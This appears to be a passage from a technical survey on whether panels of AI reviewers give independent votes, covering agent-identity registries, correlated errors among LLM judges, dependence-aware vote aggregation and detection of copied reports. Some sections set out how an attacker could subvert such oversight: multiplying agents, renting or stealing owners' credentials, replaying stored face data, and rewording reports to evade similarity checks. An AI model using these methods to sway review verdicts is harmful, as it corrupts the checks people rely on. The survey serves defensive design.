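An attacker who can't deceive the issuer has to obtain credentials from other people. The protection therefore depends on the issuer's honesty and accuracy. Accuracy gets harder to maintain as more people enroll, because the issuer has to distinguish each new face from more faces already on record. The issuer may mistakenly reject an honest person as a duplicate or accept the same person twice.

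### One person, many agents

A person can legitimately run many agents. The average on Moltbook is nearly ninety per person, and a firm may want separate agents to check security, style and cost. A rule of one agent per person would forbid this. But if all ninety agents can vote with one credential, the credential does not limit the person's influence.

The solution is to let people run any number of agents but count votes by owner. This requires identifying which agents share an owner, not just verifying that each has a real person behind it.

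A credential can show which agents belong to the same person without revealing that person's name. It can generate a code that stays the same for one person within one service but differs in every other service. All of that person's agents would show the same code when they vote, so the system could group them. A credential that looks new on every use would protect privacy better, but the system could not count votes by owner.

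Companies also make it harder to count separate parties. A company's five hundred employees are distinct people, but their employer may decide how all their agents vote. One person can also set up several companies. Proof of personhood identifies people and company registers identify legal entities, but counting parties requires knowing who controls the votes.

### Agent identifiers tied to an owner

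Two recent proposals would attach an accountable owner to every agent. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that agents can't bear legal responsibility, so each one needs a link to a person or organisation that can. Their system, BAID, begins with an identity check called zkKYC, in which an approved institution checks the user and issues a signed credential. The user then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement such as "this person is over 18" is true without revealing anything else.

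After the check, BAID creates a contract for the user on a blockchain, and the user adds agents to a list in this contract. Each agent's identifier combines codes for its program and its settings, a name and the user's identifier. An agent can also prove, through a form of attestation, that it is running the registered program for its registered user.

A system could use the public list to count votes by owner, but the paper's registration procedure doesn't check whether a user has registered before. The proof hides who the user is, so the contract can't detect a repeat registration without an extra mechanism, such as the fixed code described above. The identifiers also need not correspond to whole organisations. In the paper's example, the owner is a laptop retailer's sales division, so a retailer with four divisions might count as four owners.

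Fees would not prevent one owner from posing as several. In tests, Lin and colleagues measured about 390,000 units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computation, which users pay for) to register a user and 508,000 to register an agent. Listing five agents honestly under one user takes about 2.9 million units, while registering each under a separate user takes 4.5 million. Posing as five owners raises the fee by only about half, so prevention depends almost entirely on the identity check.

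On an ordinary computer, BAID's prototype took 15 seconds to generate a proof for the user's face, 31 seconds for the agent's settings and about 40 seconds for each turn of the agent's work. Other parties could check each proof in under a tenth of a second. A reviewer that takes twenty turns would spend about 13 minutes generating proofs, which is acceptable for a major code release but not for routine changes.

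*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general design, the ABCD framework, which records an agent's algorithm, behaviour, cryptographic identity and delegation. The delegation record lists the agent's owner, its permissions and their expiry date. The owner can revoke the permissions earlier. The paper outlines how to build the framework from existing software but reports no prototype.

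Ramil and colleagues prove a theorem called "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", which states that someone without an agent's private key can't pass as that agent, except with negligible probability. This protects against impersonation but not against Sybil attacks, in which every identity has its own valid key. They acknowledge this in a remark after the proof and rely on registration fees to prevent mass creation. Yet their threat model assumes that attackers can register valid identities at negligible cost, and the ERC-8004 registries attracted over 170,000 agents despite charging fees.

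The framework also lets human owners use existing identifiers, such as an email address or an identifier they generate themselves. Each agent would then have a provable owner, but one person can have many such identifiers, and the system could not determine whether two owners were the same person. If the owner is pseudonymous, the record may show the responsible owner's identifier but not whom to sue. Ramil and colleagues concede that the framework can't force anyone to pay for damage beyond money locked up in advance.

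### Borrowed, bought and stolen identities

Even a perfect register of people can't show who controls their votes. An attacker can pay people to use their credentials or trick them into helping. Yu and colleagues point out that attackers can copy CAPTCHAs onto their own sites, where unsuspecting visitors solve them. Attackers can also steal internet addresses, take over thousands of home computers, or bribe and threaten honest users.

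Renting identities is profitable if an attacker needs *k* more owners to win a vote, each charges *p*, and the verdict is worth more than *kp* to the attacker. In the earlier example, where one operator runs five of nine reviewers, the attacker loses 1 to 4 when votes are counted by owner, so it needs four more owners to win 5 to 4. At $50 each, they would cost $200. Counting by owner may therefore protect the rating of a cheap service, but not the approval of code that guards a large sum of money.

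Designers can raise the price an attacker pays for identities in several ways. If an identity can't be transferred, unlike an ERC-8004 agent token, a buyer can't take over its reputation. If owners have to renew their credentials regularly, an attacker can't stockpile old ones. If owners have to appear in person for each renewal, the attacker has to keep paying them. Owners who would lose a deposit for lending an identity will charge more to lend it, provided the system can detect the loan.

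Face recognition offers limited protection. The proof in BAID shows that a stored set of face measurements matches a new one but, as the protocol states it, not that a camera has just taken the new set. Someone with the agent's files could perhaps submit the stored measurements as both sets, and an owner who wanted to rent out the agent could hand over those files. A stricter check would need evidence from the camera itself, but a willing owner could still sit in front of the camera and approve whatever the attacker asked.

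Theft is harder to handle, because the owner has done nothing wrong. If an attacker takes over agents belonging to four different owners, the register correctly shows four owners and the system counts four votes. Owner records can help trace the agents and warn the owners afterwards, but they don't prevent the false verdict.

### The privacy objection

Requiring proof of identity creates problems for honest reviewers. A person who wants to report a dangerous agent may fear its owner. Registers of faces and irises attract thieves and governments, and people can't change their irises after a leak as they would a password. Yu and colleagues raised similar objections to central authorities in general. Users worldwide may not agree on an authority to trust, demands for sensitive information drive people away, and the authority becomes a single point of failure.

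Defenders of identity checks reply that a system doesn't need access to the information behind a credential. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that a reviewer is a registered person without revealing anything else. Pseudonym parties don't require documents, and some designs keep biometric data on the user's device.

These replies work for the voting system, but other parties may still learn a lot. An issuer that checks passports knows who received a credential. BAID's public list connects all of a user's agents, so anyone who links one agent to a person can identify the owner of the rest. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their framework publish measurements of their behaviour, which competitors could use to work out how the agents operate.

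Much of the conflict comes from using one identifier for two purposes. Counting votes only requires a way to tell whether two agents have the same owner. To hold someone liable for damage, there must be a name or money that can be seized. A review system could therefore group agents by an anonymous code and leave the names with an issuer that reveals them only under a court order. People would still have to trust the issuer, and the scheme would exclude anyone without the documents or equipment the issuer requires.

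## How many independent votes does a panel of AI judges contain?

The panels of AI judges that researchers have measured contain about two to three independent votes, whether they have nine judges or 21. A register of owners would not reveal this shortfall, because judges with different owners, built by different companies, still tend to be wrong about the same things. Grouping judges by the company that made them accounts for only part of the overlap in their errors.

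### From shared errors to effective votes

To compare two judges' mistakes, researchers give both judges the same items with known answers. They write 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and 0 for each item it gets right. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *p*₁₂ is the share of items that both judges get wrong, the correlation of their errors is

ρ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

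The correlation is 0 if the judges share no more errors than expected by chance, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Suppose two judges are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of items. If both are wrong on 19.5% instead, the correlation is 0.5.

The effective number of votes is how many fully independent votes would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones. The formula follows from the variance of the panel's result:

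1. Suppose *n* judges all have error rate *p*, and every pair has correlation ρ. Each judge's score of 0 or 1 then has variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*).
2. The share of judges who are wrong on an item has variance σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.
3. For *k* independent judges, the same share has variance σ²/*k*.
4. The two variances are equal when *k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The panel has *n* effective votes when ρ = 0 and one when ρ = 1. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel can have more than 2.5 effective votes. In practice, researchers use the mean correlation over all pairs of judges, which makes the result approximate when the judges' error rates differ.

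*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the factor 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ to papers by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992, while Kohli takes it from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. The 2026 paper also reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from a single model. Asking one model repeatedly therefore yields at most 1.9 effective votes at the lowest of those correlations, and barely more than one at the highest.

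A panel with more effective votes is not always more accurate. Suppose every judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a misleading detail fools most of them. Within each type of item, the judges err independently. A single judge is right 76% of the time overall, and a very large panel is right 80% of the time, because its majority is nearly always right on the ordinary items and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones. The correlation between the judges' errors is 0.43, which limits the panel to 2.3 effective votes, however many judges it has.

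If each judge is right on 45% of the misleading items, the ceiling rises to about 4.8 votes, but the large panel is still right only 80% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge (81%). *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability of meeting a situation in which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Nine models and a hundred people

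Kohli tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human label as the right answer. Each test had 1,000 items, split equally between low, medium and high human disagreement. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two AI answers.

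| | MNLI (main) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
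| Effective votes of ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 | – |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, and on three of the four tests it did noticeably worse. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a designer would need known answers to find out which judge is best. On the main dataset, the first five judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four together add only 0.22.

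To predict the accuracy of independent judges, Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each label, depending on which label is correct. Kohli made separate estimates for three levels of difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, then simulated the panel 10,000 times on every item, with each judge voting independently at its own estimated rates. On the main dataset, the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real majority. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

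Kohli used a permutation test to check whether the correlation could be due to chance. The test shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the error rates but breaks any connection between judges. Over 10,000 shuffles, the mean correlation averaged 0.060 and never reached the observed 0.391.

The test rules out chance, and it rules out human disagreement as the main explanation. It can't rule out that some items are easy for people but hard for every model, like the misleading items in the example above. This hardly matters for counting votes, since the judges share errors either way.

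A more serious problem is that some of the errors may not be errors. On the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Of the 51, 36 came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. The judges may share a reasonable minority reading. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

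The nine judges all gave the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the judges' answers more random left the effective number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

People seem to repeat one another's mistakes less than models do. Kohli sampled ten human labels per item and found that they were equivalent to between four and six effective votes. For nine people, the formula gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 on the three datasets, still well above the models. The human advantage is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it because the correct label is defined as the most common human one. This means the 100 people can never all be wrong about an item, as the nine models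 can.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

Nine judges are a small sample of the models available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 that rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. When two models on a leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. Pairs on Helm had done so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Pairs on Hugging Face had done so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

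These percentages can't go into the formula for effective votes, because they don't include how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes a similar limitation of its own measure, which covers only questions that every model in a group gets wrong, so it doesn't show whether the group answers more questions correctly.

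The leaderboards are more useful for finding out which models err alike. The researchers ran a regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to a pair's agreement on wrong answers:

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

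On Helm, high accuracy increases agreement between models about six times as much as coming from the same company does. A designer who picks the best model from each company may therefore end up with judges that make similar mistakes. This seems to have happened when Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies. That panel had 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average set of seven judges.

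Some overlaps have no known explanation. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A system that grouped judges by company would count them as two independent votes.

Shared errors also distort the verdict when one model judges another, because a judge will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In the HELM data, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

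Most of these models are now old, but newer ones also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two "decision models". A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, but its mistakes still overlapped with those of the language models. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

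These are only the most confident errors, so the overlap on other errors may be lower. The human raters whose labels served as the standard also had different instructions than the judges, so some of the shared errors could come from the wording of the task.

### Effective votes in a grouped panel

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 21 judges at Amazon. Each judge reads a product description and decides whether a claim about the product, such as "color: silver", is correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The panel uses seven models, each from a different company, with three different prompts for each model.

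Errors had a mean correlation of 0.53 between judges that used the same model and 0.34 between judges that used different models. The mean over all 210 pairs was 0.36, so the 21 judges contained about 2.6 effective votes (21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36)).

The formula can be extended to any panel of *N* judges in equal groups of *m*. Let *w* be the correlation within a group and *b* the correlation between groups. Each judge has *m* − 1 colleagues in its own group and *N* − *m* judges outside it, so the effective number of votes is

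*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*w* + (*N* − *m*)*b*)

With the correlations from SynthAVE, *w* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.34, the formula gives:

| Panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| Nine judges from one family | 1.7 |
| Nine judges from three families | 2.2 |
| Nine judges from nine families | 2.4 |
| 21 judges from seven families | 2.6 |
| One judge from each of an unlimited number of families | 2.9 |

A panel of nine judges from one family contains only 1.7 independent votes because the judges' errors are correlated. Replacing them with judges from nine different families adds only 0.7 of a vote. Most of the loss comes from errors that all the families share, which grouping by family can't reveal. A system that counted a three-family panel as three independent votes would overcount, since the panel contains only 2.2.

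Even this may overstate the value of mixing families. In SynthAVE a "family" is a single model with three prompts, while in practice a family usually contains different models from one company. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 between companies. With those values, nine judges would count as about 2.0 independent votes if they came from one company and 2.2 if they came from nine. Each of the three most correlated pairs in that panel combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Company is therefore a rough guide to shared errors, and a designer who has test items with known answers should measure those errors directly.

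A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best judge. Scarinci and colleagues report that their panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best judge. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. On average, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

But the way the researchers chose the right answers favoured the panel. The software that generated the products had already given each one a label. If the panel's majority agreed with this label, as it did in 88.9% of cases, the researchers accepted it without human review. In those cases the panel was right by definition, and any judge that disagreed with it was marked wrong. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and rejected 12. This implies that the panel's score is about two points too high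 and leaves open whether the panel beats its best judge.

Other studies found that panels had little or no advantage over their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from its five best judges. The most accurate panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

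### Counting votes that depend on one another

A system could also keep the same judges and combine their votes more cleverly. Kohli tried three methods on the main dataset, where a simple majority scored 72.0%:

- The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, scored 70.7%.
- Weighting each judge by its accuracy scored 72.2%.
- Giving less weight to judges whose errors repeat those of others scored 72.4%.

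The last method was unstable. On RewardBench it closed a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, but on AlphaNLI it lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%. The other two methods closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from the panel.

That conclusion is too general, because the formula assumes that every judge has equal weight. In the earlier example, five of the nine voters were copies of one another. If the other four are independent, ten of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest 0, so the mean is 0.28 and the panel has 2.8 effective votes. If the copies can be identified, counting them as one vote gives five independent votes. But if every pair has the same correlation of 0.28 and all the judges are equally accurate, there is no reason to give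 any judge less weight. Grouping therefore helps most when a few judges are near-copies, as in a Sybil attack, and least when all the judges are moderately alike, as in Kohli's panel.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, go further and use the pattern of agreement itself as evidence. Physicists developed Ising models to describe magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to align. Here, judges take the place of atoms. Let *J*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For each possible true answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

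exp( Σ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ )

The second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The number *h*ⱼ reflects how readily judge *j* votes yes. The coupling *W*ⱼₖ is positive if judges *j* and *k* vote yes together more often than they would if their votes were independent, and negative if less often.

The system compares how probable the observed votes would be if the true answer were yes with how probable they would be if it were no. If the couplings between judges are the same in both cases, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is a weighted vote. If the couplings differ, the best rule keeps a term for each pair, so agreement between two particular judges can count for or against an answer.

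In an extreme case, all the information in the votes lies in how strongly the judges agree. Suppose each judge votes yes half the time whatever the true answer is, so no single vote is informative. Suppose also that nearly all the judges vote the same way when the answer is yes, but split evenly when it is no. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, while one that uses the level of agreement will almost always be right if the panel is large.

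The system can fit the model without known answers. It estimates the answers from the votes, uses them to estimate the judges' habits and couplings, then updates the answers and repeats. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek served as judges in the tests. They decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
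|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both answers | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The Ising models beat the weighted vote by 6 to 10 points. In a preprint from early 2026, Balasubramanian and colleagues had found gains of 3 to 8 points with six judges, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular panel. On summaries, most of the improvement over a simple majority came from weighting the judges rather than from modeling their dependence.

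These gains are hard to reconcile with Kohli's pessimism, but the two studies used different tasks and Kohli didn't test Ising models. The table also omits the best single judge, so we can't tell whether the Ising panel was better than one well-chosen model. In Kohli's study, the best single judge beat a simple majority on three of four tests. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach by modeling hidden causes that judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

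In the fitted couplings, family also matters more for some tasks than others. For toxicity, the average coupling was between 0.44 and 0.57 within the Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek families, and 0.30 across families. For relevance, it was between 0.40 and 0.48 within families and 0.38 across them. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' own figures for summaries, the two DeepSeek models had a coupling of 0.098, below the average of 0.111 across families, although they say on their conference poster that couplings within families are consistently higher.

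Dependence between judges also affects how many approvals a panel should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model could be used to set the threshold when wrongly accepting an item is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse.

All these methods need the same judges to vote on many of the same items. With ten judges, the Ising model with separate couplings has 45 couplings and ten individual tendencies for each answer. The researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. A company can collect that much data by running its own panel on old cases, but in a public registry such as ERC-8004, most pairs of reviewers have probably never rated the same agent.

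## Can reports alone reveal that they come from one source?

Reports alone cannot reliably reveal a shared source, because a copy and an independent report can be identical. Clues such as shared wording, names and mistakes expose most plain copies, but they expose few reports whose authors have reworked a source and added their own material. The question matters most for unfamiliar reviewers, who have no shared voting history that a system could use to measure their errors.

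### A report that adds no information

Bara gives an exact definition of a redundant report. Let Θ be the unknown fact, *R* the reports that the system has already admitted, and *Z* a further report. *Z* is an epistemic Sybil if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

The vertical bar means "given". The left side, called conditional mutual information, is the average amount by which *Z* reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows *R*. If it is zero, reading *Z* never changes what a perfect reasoner who knows *R* believes about Θ.

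The definition of an epistemic Sybil doesn't depend on authorship or wording. A new argument in new words can be one, and two identical reports can both be informative if their authors made separate observations. Whether a report is redundant also depends on what the system already has. For example, a summary of a credit-rating report is useful to a system that hasn't seen the rating, but not to one that has the full text.

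An ideal rule for combining reports would reach the same conclusion with or without an epistemic Sybil. Whether a rule can do this depends on whether it has only the text of the reports or also authenticated records of their sources. Bara offers no general way to calculate the information in a real report, since that would require knowing the probability of every combination of facts and reports.

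### Two identical reports, two correct beliefs

Bara proves that the text of reports does not always reveal whether they come from one source. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and two reports both answer yes. Each report on its own is right 70% of the time.

- If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, so the probability that the answer is yes is 0.70.
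- If the reports are independent, both answer yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when yes is correct and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it is wrong. The probability of yes is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

A system that sees only the reports has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The two correct beliefs are about 0.145 apart, so any single answer is wrong by at least 0.072 in one case. For reports of accuracy *p*, the unavoidable error is

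*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) / (2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²])

Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the expected error in one of the cases is still at least this large. With two reports the bound is at most about 0.075, but it grows as reports are added. Five agreeing reports of accuracy 0.7 justify a belief of 0.70 if four are copies of the fifth, and 0.986 if all are independent. The unavoidable error is half the difference, or 0.143.

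So no rule based on reports alone can both ignore every copy and give independent confirmation its full weight. But the theorem rules out only a rule that always works. Each report in the proof is a single yes or no, while real reports contain names, figures and reasons that may indicate where they came from.

### What one source can support

Reports that derive only from one evidence root can't contain more information about the truth than the root does. The reports are connected to the truth only through the root, so someone who knew everything in the root would learn nothing more about the truth from them. Summaries, translations and critiques can bring out what a document contains, but they can't add observations to it. Bara calls this the no-minting principle, and it follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Language models can find it hard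 to derive a report only from one root, because a model asked to paraphrase a document may correct it with knowledge from its training.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, had already worked out what this means for juries. Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a separate sign of the truth. In their model, the truth produces a body of evidence, and the jurors see only that evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence would mislead even an ideal juror in one case out of ten, a very large jury is right about 90% of the time. Even an unlimited number of jurors may therefore not establish guilt with the certainty a court requires. Dietrich and List assume that the analyst knows the jurors share their evidence, whereas Bara's theorem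 concerns a system that can't tell whether evidence is shared.

It would also be a mistake to count all reports from one root as a single report. Readers miss things and make slips, so a second reading can add something. Bara models this with two kinds of error:

1. The document gives a value *E* = Θ + ε, where ε is the document's own error, with variance σ².
2. Each reader reports *R*ᵢ = *E* + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is a reading error, with variance ν².
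3. If reading errors are independent, the average of *m* reports has error variance σ² + ν²/*m*.

More readings shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If σ² and ν² are both 1, the error variance is 2 for one report, 1.25 for four and 1.03 for 32. If each of the 32 readers had a separate document, the variance would be 0.06. The formula for effective votes gives the same result when the correlation is σ²/(σ² + ν²).

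Readers that run on the same model may also misread a document in the same way. If their reading errors have correlation γ, averaging can't remove γν² of the variance, so the variance can't fall below σ² + γν².

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of repeated reports for yes-or-no questions. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time and a source issues three reports. If all three agree, they are worth the following numbers of independent reports:

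| Correlation within the source | First report | Second adds | Third adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a system that counts the source once discards 0.70 of a report. The effective-votes formula only approximates this case, giving 1.88 instead of 1.70.

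Shao and colleagues also told language models to use only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had combined the reports almost perfectly without this instruction. Both followed it, and their answers got worse at every correlation below 1. Claude Haiku 5.5 had given agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction improved its answers at correlations of 0.6 and 1 but made them worse at 0 and 0.3. Shao and colleagues gave all the models the source of every report and the exact correlation, which a real system seldom has.

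### Reading one memo 32 times

Bara tested the shared-source model with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model of the Haiku class. The language model read short memos about invented companies and had to work out each company's total revenue. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter.

True revenue varied around 500 with a standard deviation of 100. The total implied by a memo differed from true revenue with a standard deviation of 50, so even a perfect reader would make some error. Because the companies were invented, the model couldn't have learned their revenue in training, and its guesses from the company name alone were useless.

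Bara then combined the estimates in two ways. One treated all reports as independent, while the other applied the shared-source formula, using the known source memo for each report. Both produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it actually does.

In the first experiment, the model read one memo up to 32 times for each of 300 companies. For the method that assumed the reports were independent, coverage fell from 94.0% with one report to 26.3% with 32. Its intervals kept shrinking although the estimates hardly improved, and with 32 reports the typical error was 5.5 times the stated standard deviation. The method given the source of the reports kept coverage between 85% and 94%.

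The second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports came from one memo, coverage was 40.0% if the reports were assumed to be independent and 86.0% if their source was known. When each report came from its own memo, coverage was 92.7% with both methods. The overconfidence therefore came from treating readings of one memo as separate evidence, not from the number of reports.

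Even with the source known, coverage fell short of 95% because the formula assumed that the model's errors were independent from one reading to the next. Under that assumption, the error variance of the average should have fallen from 7,627 with one reading to 2,678 with 32. It fell from 9,177 to only 7,510, because the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time. Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.719, and a formula that included it brought coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%.

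Bara decided to test the correlated version only after seeing the simpler one fail. But the estimate of 0.719 came from 100 other companies, so the improvement didn't come from fitting the formula to the same data.

Correlation between reading errors makes repeated readings much less valuable. With the variances Bara measured, an unlimited number of readings of one memo would be worth 3.0 reports on separate memos if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.719, they are worth only 1.2. These figures apply to one small model that was unreliable at arithmetic, reading one kind of invented document. Agents on different models might share fewer reading errors. Bara also tried a larger model, but it had no randomness setting and so couldn't provide independent repeat readings.

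### Grouping reports by their wording

A system without records of origin could treat similar reports as if they came from one source. Bara tested a common way of doing this. A program turned each report's explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then clustered reports with similar embeddings and counted each cluster once.

The test covered 200 companies, each with four reports that came from either one memo or four. After the model made its estimates, a program replaced its explanations with stock text but left the estimates unchanged. The stock text used either similar or different vocabulary across the four reports.

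Changing the vocabulary raised the average number of clusters by 1.425. Going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a cutoff chosen on separate data, the method falsely merged 62.2% of pairs from different memos with similar wording and falsely split 84.6% of pairs from the same memo with different wording. No other cutoff brought the higher of these two error rates below 84.6%. For reports on a single memo, changing the vocabulary alone reduced coverage by 12.5 percentage points.

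This result is weaker evidence against similarity than it may seem. The program inserted its stock text without using the model's estimate or explanation, so no method that compared only this text could have identified which memo the model had read. The experiment shows how badly a system can fail when someone else controls the wording. This is a realistic danger because an attacker can have a language model rewrite any report. But the experiment can't show how often ordinary wording misleads, and Bara describes it as a deliberately artificial stress test of one method. A method that also compared the revenue estimates might have done better, since estimates based on the same memo share its errors.

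### The case for similarity

Bara accepts that similar reports are more likely to have a common origin. A system can use this uncertain clue even in the example of two reports that both answer yes. If half of all such pairs are copies, the correct belief is 0.753, which is wrong for both copied and independent pairs but right on average. If the reports' text raises the probability of copying to 95%, the correct belief falls to 0.704, and if it lowers the probability to 5%, the belief rises to 0.833. The clue doesn't prove whether a particular pair is copied, but it brings the system close to the right answer in most cases.

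Shared mistakes are often the best clue that reports come from one source. Database researchers studied them because websites copy data from one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that independent sources often share true values but seldom share the same false ones. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) uses a probabilistic model in which a copier takes each entry from the other source with some fixed probability and otherwise fills it in independently.

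For example, suppose that sources are right 80% of the time, that their errors are spread evenly over 50 wrong values, and that a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source. Sharing a true value then multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while sharing a false value multiplies them by 200.

To use this clue, a system must identify the false values, but to do that it must identify who is copying. The 2009 paper's method therefore estimates the truth, each source's accuracy and the copying between sources in turn, and repeats until the estimates settle.

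*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that detecting copying by shared mistakes is ineffective when sources copy from a good source, since there are few mistakes to share. This method can also misjudge indirect relations, such as when two sources both copied from a third.

Shared mistakes are weak evidence of copying among AI overseers, because unrelated models often make the same ones. On the Helm leaderboard, models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. At that rate, a match between two wrong answers multiplies the odds of copying by at most 1.7. A shared detail that is hard to arrive at independently, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, would be much better evidence.

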